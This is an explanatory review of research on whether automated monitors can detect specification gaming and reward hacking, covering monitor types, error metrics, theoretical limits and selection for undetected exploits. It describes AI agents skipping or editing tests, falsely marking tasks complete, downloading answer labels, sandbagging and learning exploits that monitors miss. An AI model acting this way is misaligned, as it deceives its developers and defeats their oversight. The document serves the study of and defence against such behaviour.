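# Can automated monitors reliably detect specification gaming and proxy divergence?

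## What monitors look for and how their reliability is measured

Specification gaming occurs when an AI system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. When the objective is a reward given during training, researchers usually call this "reward hacking". Developers measure proxies, or stand-ins for what they want, such as user ratings for helpful conversation and test results for working code. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) argues that proxies track human aims incompletely. Training pushes a model towards whatever scores highest, whether or not anyone wanted it.

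In early cases of specification gaming, a boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups and never finished the race, and a simulated claw hovered in front of a ball so that it looked to the person rating it as if it had grabbed the ball. Gaming has since grown more elaborate, and models now write far more code than people can read, so developers leave much of the checking to monitors. These are automated checks that label a run (one attempt by a model at one task) as gamed or honest.

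### Tampering, drift and plain failure

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a clear case of gaming in a coding task. The company gave an agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, a half-written program and told it to make all the unit tests pass. Unit tests are small automatic checks that run a piece of the program and compare the result with the expected one. In one run, instead of writing the missing code, the agent added a few lines telling the test software to skip every test. Skipped tests cannot fail, but the program was still broken. This is a fairly good situation for a monitor because the gaming is a specific edit that a reviewer can point to.

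Proxy divergence is the broader problem of a proxy's score rising while the thing people wanted stalls or gets worse. It can happen without any tampering. Earlier in 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins. Rogero recounts OpenAI's explanation, which begins with a reward model, a model whose score stands in for human preference during training. OpenAI had built one to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to score outputs that mentioned mischievous creatures higher than similar outputs that didn't. Models trained on that score learned to mention creatures, and OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on their outputs, which reinforced the habit.

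In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built two tasks of this subtler kind for a small language model. In one, the model answers patients' questions and receives a reward of 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who is wrong, so flattery is partly rewarded. In the other, it writes short biographies, and the reward depends on both the number of facts and the share that are true, so a biography with many invented details can still score well.

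None of these cases involved tampering with a test. A monitor that searches the biography for tampering will find only a fluent paragraph about a historical figure. To catch the problem, it has to detect that the claims are false. The goblins are even harder to catch, because a single mention is not a fault and the problem shows only in their frequency across a great many answers.

Ordinary failure can look just like gaming from the outside. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026), a small single-author study, describes three scripted runs of a record-keeping task with six orders to reconcile. In every run the visible score is 1.0 and true progress is 0.5, so the gap alone can't show which runs were gamed. In the first run, the agent works through all six orders and makes honest mistakes on three. In the second, it does three and marks all six as complete. In the third, it does three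 and deletes the others from the list that determines the score. Kezendirane separated the runs by repairing the final state and recomputing the score. Restoring the deleted orders or clearing the unsupported completion marks lowers a gamed run's score to 0.5, while the honest failure keeps its 1.0. Honest failures are also far more common than gaming, so a monitor that treats every gap as manipulation will overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms.

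### What each kind of monitor reads

Held-out tests are the simplest kind. The developer keeps some tests hidden from the model and treats code that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones as suspect. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) held back twelve tests per programming problem to help label its data. The method takes few resources, but it can both miss hacking and flag code that isn't hacking. SpecBench, a benchmark from Bingchen Zhao and colleagues, counts the whole gap between visible and hidden results as hacking. As Kezendirane points out, though, Zhao's group reports that deliberate exploits are rare and that most of the gap comes from features that fail to work together.

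An agent can also game a task and still submit a correct answer. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to work out which noisy billing records belonged to the same customer. It found the task's public repository, downloaded the answer labels and converted them into the required format. The answer passed all ten tests, and more tests of it would not have exposed the gaming because it was correct.

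A language model that reads the agent's actions (its commands, file edits and final answer) could catch that download, but it first has to find it in a long transcript. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, assembled 169 transcripts of agents gaming machine-learning research tasks. The median transcript had more than a million characters and 264 commands, and the median hack consisted of one command. Transcripts also leave things out, such as what the grader actually took as its input. Zheng and colleagues gave a language model the task, the transcript and the score, and it correctly judged whether the agent had cheated only 36% of the time. Their own system, which also records events on the machine that hosts the test, was correct on 96% of the runs where it gave a verdict, but it abstained on 18 of 144.

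Some monitors read the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts, which may state a plan in plain words. OpenAI used GPT-4o, an older model, to monitor a stronger one during training, and it caught far more specification gaming when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues compared monitors that read only the chain of thought, only actions and answers, or everything. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than those that read only actions and answers.

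Guan and colleagues measure monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour from what the model produces. Monitorability depends on both the model and the monitor. For example, a monitor that cannot read French cannot use reasoning written in French, however candid it is. Some misbehaviour also takes no planning, so the reasoning may not reveal it. When every tool in a task was broken and the model only had to claim that it had finished, they found cases with no trace of the lie in the reasoning.

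Activation probes read a language model's internal activations instead of its text. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes as it produces each token (a word or part of one), and a probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise gaming from them. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. They trained classifiers to tell the two copies' activations apart, averaged the resulting probabilities over tokens and layers, and flagged any response whose average was above 0.5. A probe can flag a response before the model has finished writing it, and it adds little computation. Jiang and colleagues reuse activations that the agent has already computed, and their most accurate version adds 8 milliseconds.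 However, running a probe requires access to the model's internals.

The remaining kind of check plots quantities across many runs over the course of training, and developers look for shapes that honest learning would not produce. OpenAI's plot of the hacking rate had two large spikes, one for each exploit that worked in nearly all the training environments. The rate collapsed each time staff noticed the exploit and patched the bugs behind it. The plot counted only hacks that monitors had caught, so it left out any they missed. The Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen models, made a comparison that needs no labels on individual runs. It plotted scores on a benchmark of real software bugs against training steps, with and without a blocker on known hacks. The gap between two such curves is a rough estimate of how much of the score came from hacks. Curves suit drift like the goblin case, where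 frequency is the only evidence, but developers cannot use them to identify which runs to discard.

### Counting the errors

Recall is the share of gamed runs that a monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share that it fails to flag. The false alarm rate is the share of honest runs that it wrongly flags. Most monitors give each run a score and flag it if the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false alarm rate.

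A monitor can score well on these measures and still be impractical to use, because most of its alarms can be false. If a model games 2% of 100,000 runs, a monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate will correctly flag about 1,800 runs and wrongly flag about 4,900.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed runs | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Honest runs | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
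| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,700 flagged runs, 1,800 are gamed, so the monitor's precision is 27%. The other 4,900 are honest work, and the monitor missed 200 gamed runs. Raising precision to 90% without losing recall would require cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.2%. Accuracy is misleading here because this monitor labels 94.9% of runs correctly, while a monitor that never flags anything would label 98% correctly.

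The 5% false positive rate is realistic. Wong and colleagues used it to set the thresholds for both their probe and their language-model judge. The 2% gaming rate could be much higher or lower. Kunvar Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark found exploit rates between 0% and 13.9% across 13 frontier models, according to Kezendirane. With the same monitor, precision would be 82% if the model gamed 20% of its runs and under 4% if it gamed 0.2%. A developer can therefore learn almost nothing about a monitor's precision in a deployment where cheating is rare from its precision on a benchmark where cheating is common.

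Researchers have two common ways to avoid this dependence. One is to report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (or AUC), which does not depend on a threshold either. AUROC is the share of all possible pairs of one gamed run and one honest run in which the monitor gives the gamed run the higher score, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

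A monitor's measured reliability depends a good deal on which honest runs go into the pairs. Jiang and colleagues compare only runs on the same programming problem, so a monitor cannot do well just by recognising which problems are easy to cheat on. Kezendirane compares gamed runs only with honest failures whose scores also overstated their progress, which is a much harder test.

AUROC also doesn't show how a monitor performs at the threshold used in practice. With one prompt, a small monitor in Kezendirane's study caught 4 of 14 exploit attempts and flagged none of 35 honest failures. With another prompt, it caught 13 of the 14 but flagged 20 of the 35. The AUROCs, 0.64 and 0.70, give little indication of how much the rates of missed exploits and false alarms differed.

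Guan and colleagues use g-mean², which is recall multiplied by the share of honest cases that the monitor correctly passes. The monitor in the table scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. Flagging at random half the time gives 0.25, and flagging everything gives 0. They chose this metric to compare models that misbehave at different rates. F1, the usual summary of precision and recall, falls as the share of honest runs grows, even if the monitor has not changed. A monitor that is right on 99% of gamed runs and 99% of honest ones has a g-mean² of 0.98 regardless of the share of gamed runs.

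This makes g-mean² useful for comparing monitors but poor for estimating a reviewer's workload. If one run in 10,000 is gamed, about 99 of every 100 flags from the 0.98 monitor are false. G-mean² also weights missed gaming and false alarms equally. A monitor that catches half the gaming with no false alarms scores 0.5, as does one that catches all of it but flags half the honest runs.

### Knowing which runs were gamed

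All of these measures assume that the correct label for each run is known. Precision is comparatively easy to check, because a reviewer can open the flagged runs. Misses are harder to count because they are among the runs that nobody flagged, so someone must already know which runs were gamed.

One solution is to use tasks that cannot be solved as stated, so that a model that passes the tests must have subverted them. Guan and colleagues include coding problems of this kind, some with unachievable running times. Li and colleagues used a language model to insert hacking commands into honest runs and adjust the later output to match, which produced 128 of their 169 transcripts. The labels for these transcripts are exact, but the hacks did not arise from an agent's own behavior. The other 41 transcripts contain natural hacks, but a language model screened the runs for candidates before people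 audited them. The benchmark therefore omits any natural hack that the screening model overlooked, and it cannot penalize a monitor for missing one.

Some studies instead use another model's judgements as the answer key. Wilhelm and colleagues score their probe against GPT-4o's. Jiang and colleagues took most of their labels from GPT-5.4 and then checked them more carefully than is usual. A second model agreed with the labels on 95.9% of the 107,035 runs it reviewed, with a kappa of 0.90 (kappa is agreement corrected for chance, with 1 as the maximum). A human audit of 305 runs, assisted by a language model, agreed on 97.0%. Although this agreement is good, a miss rate measured this way is a rate of disagreement with another automated judge, which also misses cases and so needs checking itself.

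A monitor's reliability is also harder to measure when the model behaves well. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, do not report g-mean² on tests of this kind when there are fewer than three positive cases. A test for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, shows why this caution is needed. Monitorability seemed to drop late in a training run, but inspection showed that the model had more or less stopped sandbagging, and the monitor was scored lower for failing to explain wrong answers that were mostly ordinary mistakes.

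People also disagree about what counts as gaming. Zheng and colleagues pooled runs from three benchmarks and found that the benchmarks differed on whether to count a failed attempt, a minor breach of the rules, or an honest solution that follows an abandoned exploit. They had three annotators review every record and then settled the disagreements. Sometimes the judgement requires an expert. Li and colleagues recount that when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, watched agents compete in a contest to train a small language model quickly, it needed the contest's human maintainer to separate brittle tricks from legitimate optimisation.

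A monitor's measured reliability can depend on whether failed attempts count as cheating. Jiang and colleagues trained monitors on successful exploits only, so an agent that deleted one failing test and then failed another counted as honest. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, these monitors detected successful exploits well, with AUROCs from 0.882 to 0.987. When all attempts counted as cheating, successful or not, the same monitors scored between 0.133 and 0.650. A score below 0.5 means the monitor tends to rank cheating runs as more honest than honest ones. Failed attempts also affected Guan and colleagues' results. Their monitors often flagged a model that had tried and failed to carry out a harmful side task, and the answer key marked those flags as false alarms.

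### Three meanings of "reliable"

Nearly every published figure measures how reliable a monitor is on average, meaning how many cases of cheating it catches in some collection and how many cases it wrongly flags. This is the right measure for a developer who wants to estimate how often a finished model cheats, provided that the collection resembles what the model will actually do.

A monitor is reliable in the worst case if it misses no type of gaming, including types nobody thought to list. A capable monitor in Kezendirane's study caught all ten scripted examples of two known exploits, with no false alarms on ten honest runs. It then flagged none of 25 examples of a third exploit that its instructions did not name, in which the agent padded the list with extra orders to raise the completed fraction. The study is small and the examples are scripted, but high overall recall can hide a missed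 exploit at any scale. If the unnamed exploit made up 5% of all gaming, a monitor that caught everything else would have 95% recall but would never catch an agent that used only that exploit. Anyone who relies on a monitor to block a rare and serious failure needs worst-case reliability.

A monitor can also be reliable in the sense that it keeps working while a model is trained against it. If each flag lowers the model's reward, training favours whatever the monitor fails to flag, which may be honest work or gaming it cannot recognise. When OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning that its monitor flagged, the model cheated somewhat less, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. They built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels,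 which left them 90% or 70% accurate. These did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random mistakes contain no pattern for a model to learn. The comparison comes from one coding task and one small model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models.

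## Theory: what limits any monitor

A better prompt or a larger model could fix some monitoring failures, such as the exploit that Kezendirane's monitor missed because the monitor's instructions did not name it. Other failures would remain however capable the monitor became, and several groups have tried to prove where those limits lie. Their results apply to anything that scores or labels behaviour, from unit tests to frontier language models, but each proof depends on assumptions that real training only partly meets.

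### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Their definition compares policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the actions are possible responses and the situations are prompts. A proxy is hackable if at least one switch from one policy to another would raise the expected proxy score but lower the expected true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

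Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable if the robot definitely cleans or definitely skips each room, because a plan with a higher proxy score then never leaves fewer rooms clean.

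That guarantee no longer holds once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else scores 1 on both the proxy and the owner's reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times in ten averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the owner's reward. Training on the proxy would favour the first robot, even though the second is better for the owner.

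Skalse and colleagues prove that if training can choose from all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may act at random, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable in every environment they consider. One kind ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. The other gives every policy the same score, so it is useless for training. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes each reward function like a straight slope across the space of policies. If the proxy and the true reward both slope, but not in exactly the same direction, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

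The theorem still applies when only good policies are considered. It holds for any set of policies with some volume, where training can nudge a policy slightly in every direction. Policies within a small margin of the best proxy score form such a set, as do nearly deterministic policies. If training can choose only from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist.

The definition is so strict that one misordered pair makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find it. Skalse and colleagues note that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. They also assume a finite environment and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. In 2022, before OpenAI saw its hacking rate spike during training, they wrote that developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice.

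### The monitor as a second proxy

A developer who trains against a monitor usually subtracts a penalty for each flag:

combined score = proxy reward − λ × flag

Here "flag" is 1 if the monitor flags the run and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The combined score also turns behaviour into a number, so it is another proxy. If a whole transcript counts as a single action, the theorem applies directly, and the score is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does. A monitor that achieved this would amount to a full specification of what the developer wants, and the developer used a proxy because they lacked one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) similarly argue in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints on training in general shift the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints and their weights.

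This is a strong reason to expect hackability in an actual language model, but not quite a proof. A neural network cannot represent every distribution over transcripts, and Skalse and colleagues only partly work out what happens for infinite sets of policies that lack volume.

A second proxy can still be far better than the first. Suppose that passing the tests earns a reward of 1, gaming always passes, and honest attempts pass 35% of the time, about the solve rate Wong and colleagues use in their calculation. The monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest runs and catches exploit A 95% of the time, and each flag subtracts a penalty λ from the reward. An honest attempt then earns 0.35 − 0.05λ on average and exploit A earns 1 − 0.95λ, so honest attempts earn more when λ is above about 0.72.

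The monitor catches another exploit, B, only 10% of the time. B earns 1 − 0.10λ on average, so honest work beats it only when λ is above 13. At that point an honest attempt earns −0.30 on average, because the penalties for false alarms outweigh the reward. If the monitor never flags empty answers, a model that submits one earns 0, which is better than either. If the monitor caught B no more often than it flagged honest work, no penalty would be large enough to make honest work earn more than B.

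### What the transcript contains

Adding a penalty does nothing for a monitor that cannot tell the two kinds of run apart. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a ceiling on how well any monitor can do this from a single transcript. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of honest runs that the monitor passes, for which guessing gives 50%. The bound, which Xu notes is a classical result, is

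balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

TV is the total variation distance between the transcripts of clean runs and those of violating runs. It is the largest difference, over all sets of transcripts, between the probability that a violating run's transcript falls in the set and the probability that a clean run's does. TV is 0 if both kinds of run produce the same transcripts equally often, and 1 if no transcript could come from both. The transcripts that a monitor flags are one such set, so the monitor's recall minus its false alarm rate cannot exceed TV.

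With TV = 0.4 the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2, or 70%. This would happen if 40% of gamed runs contained a command that no honest run contains and the other 60% looked exactly like honest work. The best monitor would flag only the runs with that command, so it would catch 40% of gamed runs and correctly clear 100% of honest ones, an average of 70%. A larger model could not do better because nothing in the remaining transcripts distinguishes gamed runs from honest ones. Whenever TV = 0.4, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate can have a recall of at most 45%. A monitor with 90% recall and 5% false alarms is possible only if TV is at least 0.85.

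Nobody knows the TV of real transcripts, so Xu built a task where it is known exactly. A user asks an assistant for a personal detail, and the assistant gives either the user's own or another customer's. When both values come from the same pool and a coin toss decides which one is the user's, the transcript contains no evidence of a leak and the TV is 0. Xu then made a chosen share of the leaked values the wrong type, such as a blood group in reply to a question about a delivery address, and the TV equals that share.

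At TV = 0, all nine language models Xu tested performed at chance, which is the best any monitor could do. At TV = 1, a 20-line program that checked each value against the possible values for its field scored 100%. The nine models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%.

Most of this shortfall was wasted information, evidence in the transcript that the monitor did not use. Xu added one sentence to the prompt asking whether the value was the right kind for the field. Across the seven models tested both ways, the average score rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to the ceiling. At TV = 0, the added sentence changed nothing because the transcript lacked the necessary information. Xu also distinguishes evidence that only a monitor with special knowledge could use. When the leaked value was a specific value of the right type that only Xu's program had singled out, TV was still 1,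 but the models scored 49.8%.

Better instructions can help a monitor use information it already has, but if the information is missing, the monitor needs new evidence. Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is an example. When a model agrees with a user who happens to be right, the transcript cannot show whether it would also have agreed with a wrong one. Running the model again with the user's opinion reversed can show this. In Xu's test, monitors scored 49.6% from one transcript and 83.9% when they had both runs and a rule for comparing them, although individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. On the data leaks, monitors scored only 50.4% when asked to imagine the second run, compared with 90.0% when given the actual run and the rule.

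Comparing runs also requires deciding which differences count. Monitors that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail and 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When Xu told them to flag any difference, they caught 90.4% of leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean replies.

The bound holds for any monitor, but the test scores are much less general. Xu tested data leaks and sycophancy, not tampering with tests, and the models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind the current frontier. The first version of the benchmark also had a giveaway, which Xu later removed, because the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Two frontier language models missed this bias when they checked and approved all 40 domains, but a simple statistical test found it.

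*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) provides some evidence from reward hacking itself. Replacing a weak monitor, GPT-4.1-mini, with the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna raised g-mean² by an average of only 0.09 on one version of the measure and 0.12 on another. A stronger monitor helped only when the chain of thought contained something that predicted the rewarded behaviour.

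### What the training record contains

During training, developers can look at the full history of rewards as well as single transcripts, but *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that this history alone cannot expose gaming. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automated check called a verifier gives each response a reward of 1 or 0.

A monitor that works only from the training record cannot distinguish a world where every response the verifier accepts is correct from one where the same verifier accepts some wrong responses. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both worlds, so training makes the same updates and leaves the same record. In Xu's terms, TV is 0. The monitor will therefore raise the alarm equally often in both worlds, and every alarm in the first is false. Moya and colleagues also prove that no adjustment to training based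 on the record alone can guarantee less gaming without losing any correct responses.

A rising reward is therefore weak evidence of progress. Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of responses at first and 80% later, while the gamed share of accepted responses grows from 30% to 60%. The reward rises steeply, but the share of all responses that are correct falls from 35% to 32%.

The proof treats any labelling of the accepted responses as correct or incorrect as possible if it fits the verifier's verdicts. A held-out test can rule out many of these labellings, as can a language model that understands code, because both add information about correctness from outside the record. The result therefore does not apply to monitors that use such information, but it does show that their ability to tell correct accepted responses from incorrect ones comes entirely from that information.

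Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted responses for correctness and using the results to correct training. They tested this on a small language model trained to rewrite a string of digits, with a verifier that checked only the last two. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses raised the share of correct responses to 95.2%, though these audits made no errors and real ones would.

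*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) uses a general theory of evaluation to arrive at a similar remedy, which is either to widen the range of things the evaluator can tell apart or to add a channel that the evaluated system does not control. The logs that Zheng and colleagues took from the machine hosting the test are an example of such a channel.

### Errors inside the monitor

Even when the evidence is there, a monitor can misread it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, compare real monitors with an ideal one that reads only the prompt and the chain of thought. The ideal monitor has the exact probability of every output that could follow that reasoning, and it labels each output correctly. A real monitor approximates both, and Anwar and colleagues prove that

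monitor error ≤ information gap + elicitation error

The information gap is the difference between what the monitor expects the model to do and what the model tends to do. The elicitation error is the difference between the monitor's judgement of an output and the correct label. Suppose a model's reasoning ends with a plan to "handle the two listed cases directly", and the model then writes a program that only returns the two expected answers. A monitor that mistook the plan for ordinary debugging has an information gap, while one that foresaw the program but judged it acceptable has an elicitation error.

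Both terms are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are 0 when two distributions match and grow as they differ. The monitor's accuracy is within √(2 × error) of the ideal monitor's, where error is the sum of the two terms. With an information gap of 0.02 and an elicitation error of 0.03, the monitor could be up to √0.10, or about 32 percentage points, less accurate than the ideal. Because this bound is loose, the decomposition is more useful for diagnosing a monitor than for predicting its score.

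If the reasoning reveals nothing about gaming, even the ideal monitor fails, so a real monitor can have no error on either term and still be useless. Despite its name, the "information gap" does not measure this missing information. Anwar and colleagues give a separate bound for it: reading the reasoning as well as the prompt can improve the ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information between the reasoning and the label, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. If I is 0.02, the improvement is at most 20 percentage points.

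Reasoning can also shape the output without revealing specification gaming. For example, a chain of thought might determine a program's algorithm and variable names without showing whether the program treats the test cases specially.

Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be a larger problem than the information gap for now, since current models have little ability to hide information in their reasoning. If so, larger monitors, more computation and better prompts should all help. If models learned to reason in a private code, the information gap would become the larger problem. Using a model to monitor itself would remove that gap but leave the elicitation error.

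Their analysis assumes that the label depends only on the prompt and the final output. It doesn't cover the agent that downloaded the answer labels for its billing records, because the gaming was in how the agent got its answer, not in the answer itself.

### Selection for what the monitor misses

Xu's bound and Anwar and colleagues' decomposition both describe a monitor facing a given mix of behaviour, but training changes that mix. In the earlier example, the monitor catches exploit A 95% of the time and exploit B 10% of the time. If 90% of gamed runs use A and 10% use B, its recall is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 86.5%.

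Suppose the developer discards every flagged run and trains the model to imitate the rest. Of every 1,000 gamed runs, this leaves 45 of the 900 that used exploit A and 90 of the 100 that used exploit B. If the retrained model games in those proportions, exploit B makes up two thirds of its gaming, and the unchanged monitor's recall falls to about 38%. After another round of filtering and retraining, recall falls to about 12%.

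This example uses invented numbers and omits the benefit of filtering. The filter removes most gamed runs in the first round, so gaming could become much rarer. Whether it stays rare depends on how often honest runs survive filtering compared with gamed ones. The table adds honest runs to the example. It assumes that the model games 20% of runs at first, that honest attempts pass the tests at a constant rate of 35%, that the monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, and that the developer keeps only runs that pass the tests without a flag.

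| | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed runs as a share of all runs | 20% | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| Exploit B as a share of gamed runs | 10% | 67% | 97% | over 99% |
| Recall | 86.5% | 38% | 12% | 10% |
| Flagged runs as a share of all runs | 21% | 8% | 6% | 7% |

Gaming falls by half and then rises above its starting level. Meanwhile, the share of runs that the monitor flags falls from 21% to about 7% and stays there, so a developer who watched only the flags would think the problem was mostly solved. The flag rate, now a proxy for the gaming rate, has diverged from it. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) describes this ambiguity in actual training. Among runs that differed only in random seed, some had little hacking and others consisted almost entirely of hacking, yet both had the same low monitor score.

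Real training can go better or worse than the table. Honest skill usually improves, which would slow or prevent the return of gaming, and a model might never find exploit B. It might also find an exploit outside the example. The effect depends on the monitor catching one exploit more often than the other. If it caught both equally often, filtering would not change the mix and recall would stay the same. Wong and colleagues' monitors made random errors, so they caught all exploits equally often. They calculate that, with the 90% accurate monitor, the expected reward is 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, and the trained models behaved accordingly.

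### Staying close to a reference policy

Skalse and colleagues' theorem covers policies that training might never reach. Laidlaw and colleagues get a more hopeful result by measuring how far a trained policy has moved from a reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal under ordinary behaviour, and they define a proxy by its correlation, r, with the true reward under the reference policy.

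One example from Laidlaw and colleagues is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times because the two are correlated when people drive normally. But when they trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block on-ramps, so their behaviour would not have revealed the flaw in the proxy.

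Their theorem puts a floor under the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in units of its standard deviations. The last term, the chi-squared divergence, measures how much the new policy differs from the reference policy in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there. It grows very quickly when the new policy often does something the reference policy rarely did.

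Suppose χ² is 1 and the proxy has risen by 0.9. If r is 0.8, the true reward has risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. If r is 0.3, this lower bound is about −0.18, so the true reward may have fallen. A developer can train on the proxy minus a penalty for divergence, and the true reward must have improved as long as the lower bound is above zero.

A monitor can help here even if it can be hacked. If subtracting a penalty for its flags raises the correlation from 0.8 to 0.95, the factor √(1 − r²) falls from 0.6 to 0.31. As the model moves away from the reference policy, the floor then drops about half as fast as it would without the penalty.

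To use this guarantee, however, the developer has to know r, which requires correct labels for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. Moya and colleagues prove that keeping a model close to its starting point cannot, by itself, guarantee less gaming without losing correct responses. The theorem is compatible with their proof because r provides outside information about correctness that the training record lacks.

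The trained policy also must not do anything that the reference policy never does, and making rare behaviour common is penalised heavily. If the reference policy uses an exploit once in 10,000 runs and the trained policy uses it in half of them, the divergence is about 2,500. With r = 0.8, the proxy would then have to rise by 30 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed anything. This protects well against rare exploits, but the penalty is just as heavy for an excellent honest solution that the reference policy would find once in 10,000 runs, and developers use reinforcement learning partly to get such solutions.

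The theorem also doesn't always guarantee an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where a better policy exists but the theorem's lower bound on improvement is never above zero. Where the bound can be positive, the guaranteed gain is at most half of √χ² when r is 0.8, and about 15% of it when r is 0.3.

Developers of language models already use a related penalty, but it compares the probabilities of individual actions. For a chatbot that gives a single response, this is equivalent to comparing whole runs. For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement, because small changes at each step can add up to a very different outcome. In a simulator of insulin treatment, they found that policies with the action-by-action penalty did no better than the reference policy. Penalising divergence in the situations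 the policy reached, which their theorem supports, produced a large improvement.

In all five environments, training on the proxy without a penalty gave a lower true reward than the reference policy's, and the recommended penalty prevented this. The share of the possible gain it captured varied widely. In the insulin environment, the penalised policy did almost as well as one trained directly on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the best penalised policy raised the true reward from −12.26 to −10.24, while training on the true reward reached −2.65.

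## Tests on labelled examples of gaming

Nobody can calculate Xu's ceiling for real transcripts, so researchers collect runs whose labels they trust, hide the labels from a monitor and count its mistakes. In nearly all of the tests below, the monitored model had finished its work and was not adapting to the monitor, which makes the conditions about the easiest a monitor will face.

### Gaming made to order

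*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests. It has 1,505 pairs of samples (3,010 in total), each with one acceptable and one misbehaving response to the same request. A monitor therefore can't score well just by learning which requests attract misbehaviour. Specification gaming makes up 876 of the samples, and the rest cover sycophancy and safety violations such as insecure code.

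Yang and colleagues produced the gaming examples by adding a temptation to questions from existing tests of programming, incident response and professional judgement. For example, they added a line telling the model that the system would trust the model's own report of whether the tests had passed. GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 wrote the responses. Two PhD students reviewed them, and a response counted as gaming only if both agreed. Requiring agreement makes the labels more reliable but probably makes the test easier, because it removes borderline cases.

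Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models as monitors, mostly cheap ones, since a monitor that reads everything is expensive to run. Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and false alarm rates varied about as much. Models that missed less gaming tended to flag more honest work, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash had some of the lowest miss rates and moderately high false alarm rates, while GPT-oss-120b rarely flagged honest work but missed a lot of gaming. The correlation is far from perfect, so the models also differ in skill. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast had the best balance.

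On specification gaming alone, Gemini-2.5-Flash missed 21% of the gamed responses and flagged 55% of the honest ones. When the prompt also required it to quote its evidence, it missed only 5% but flagged 75% of the honest responses. Recall minus the false alarm rate was 24 points with the first prompt and 20 with the second, so the second prompt made the monitor flag more responses but no better at distinguishing gamed from honest ones. The false alarm rates may be unusually high because the honest responses answered requests that contained the same temptation to game.

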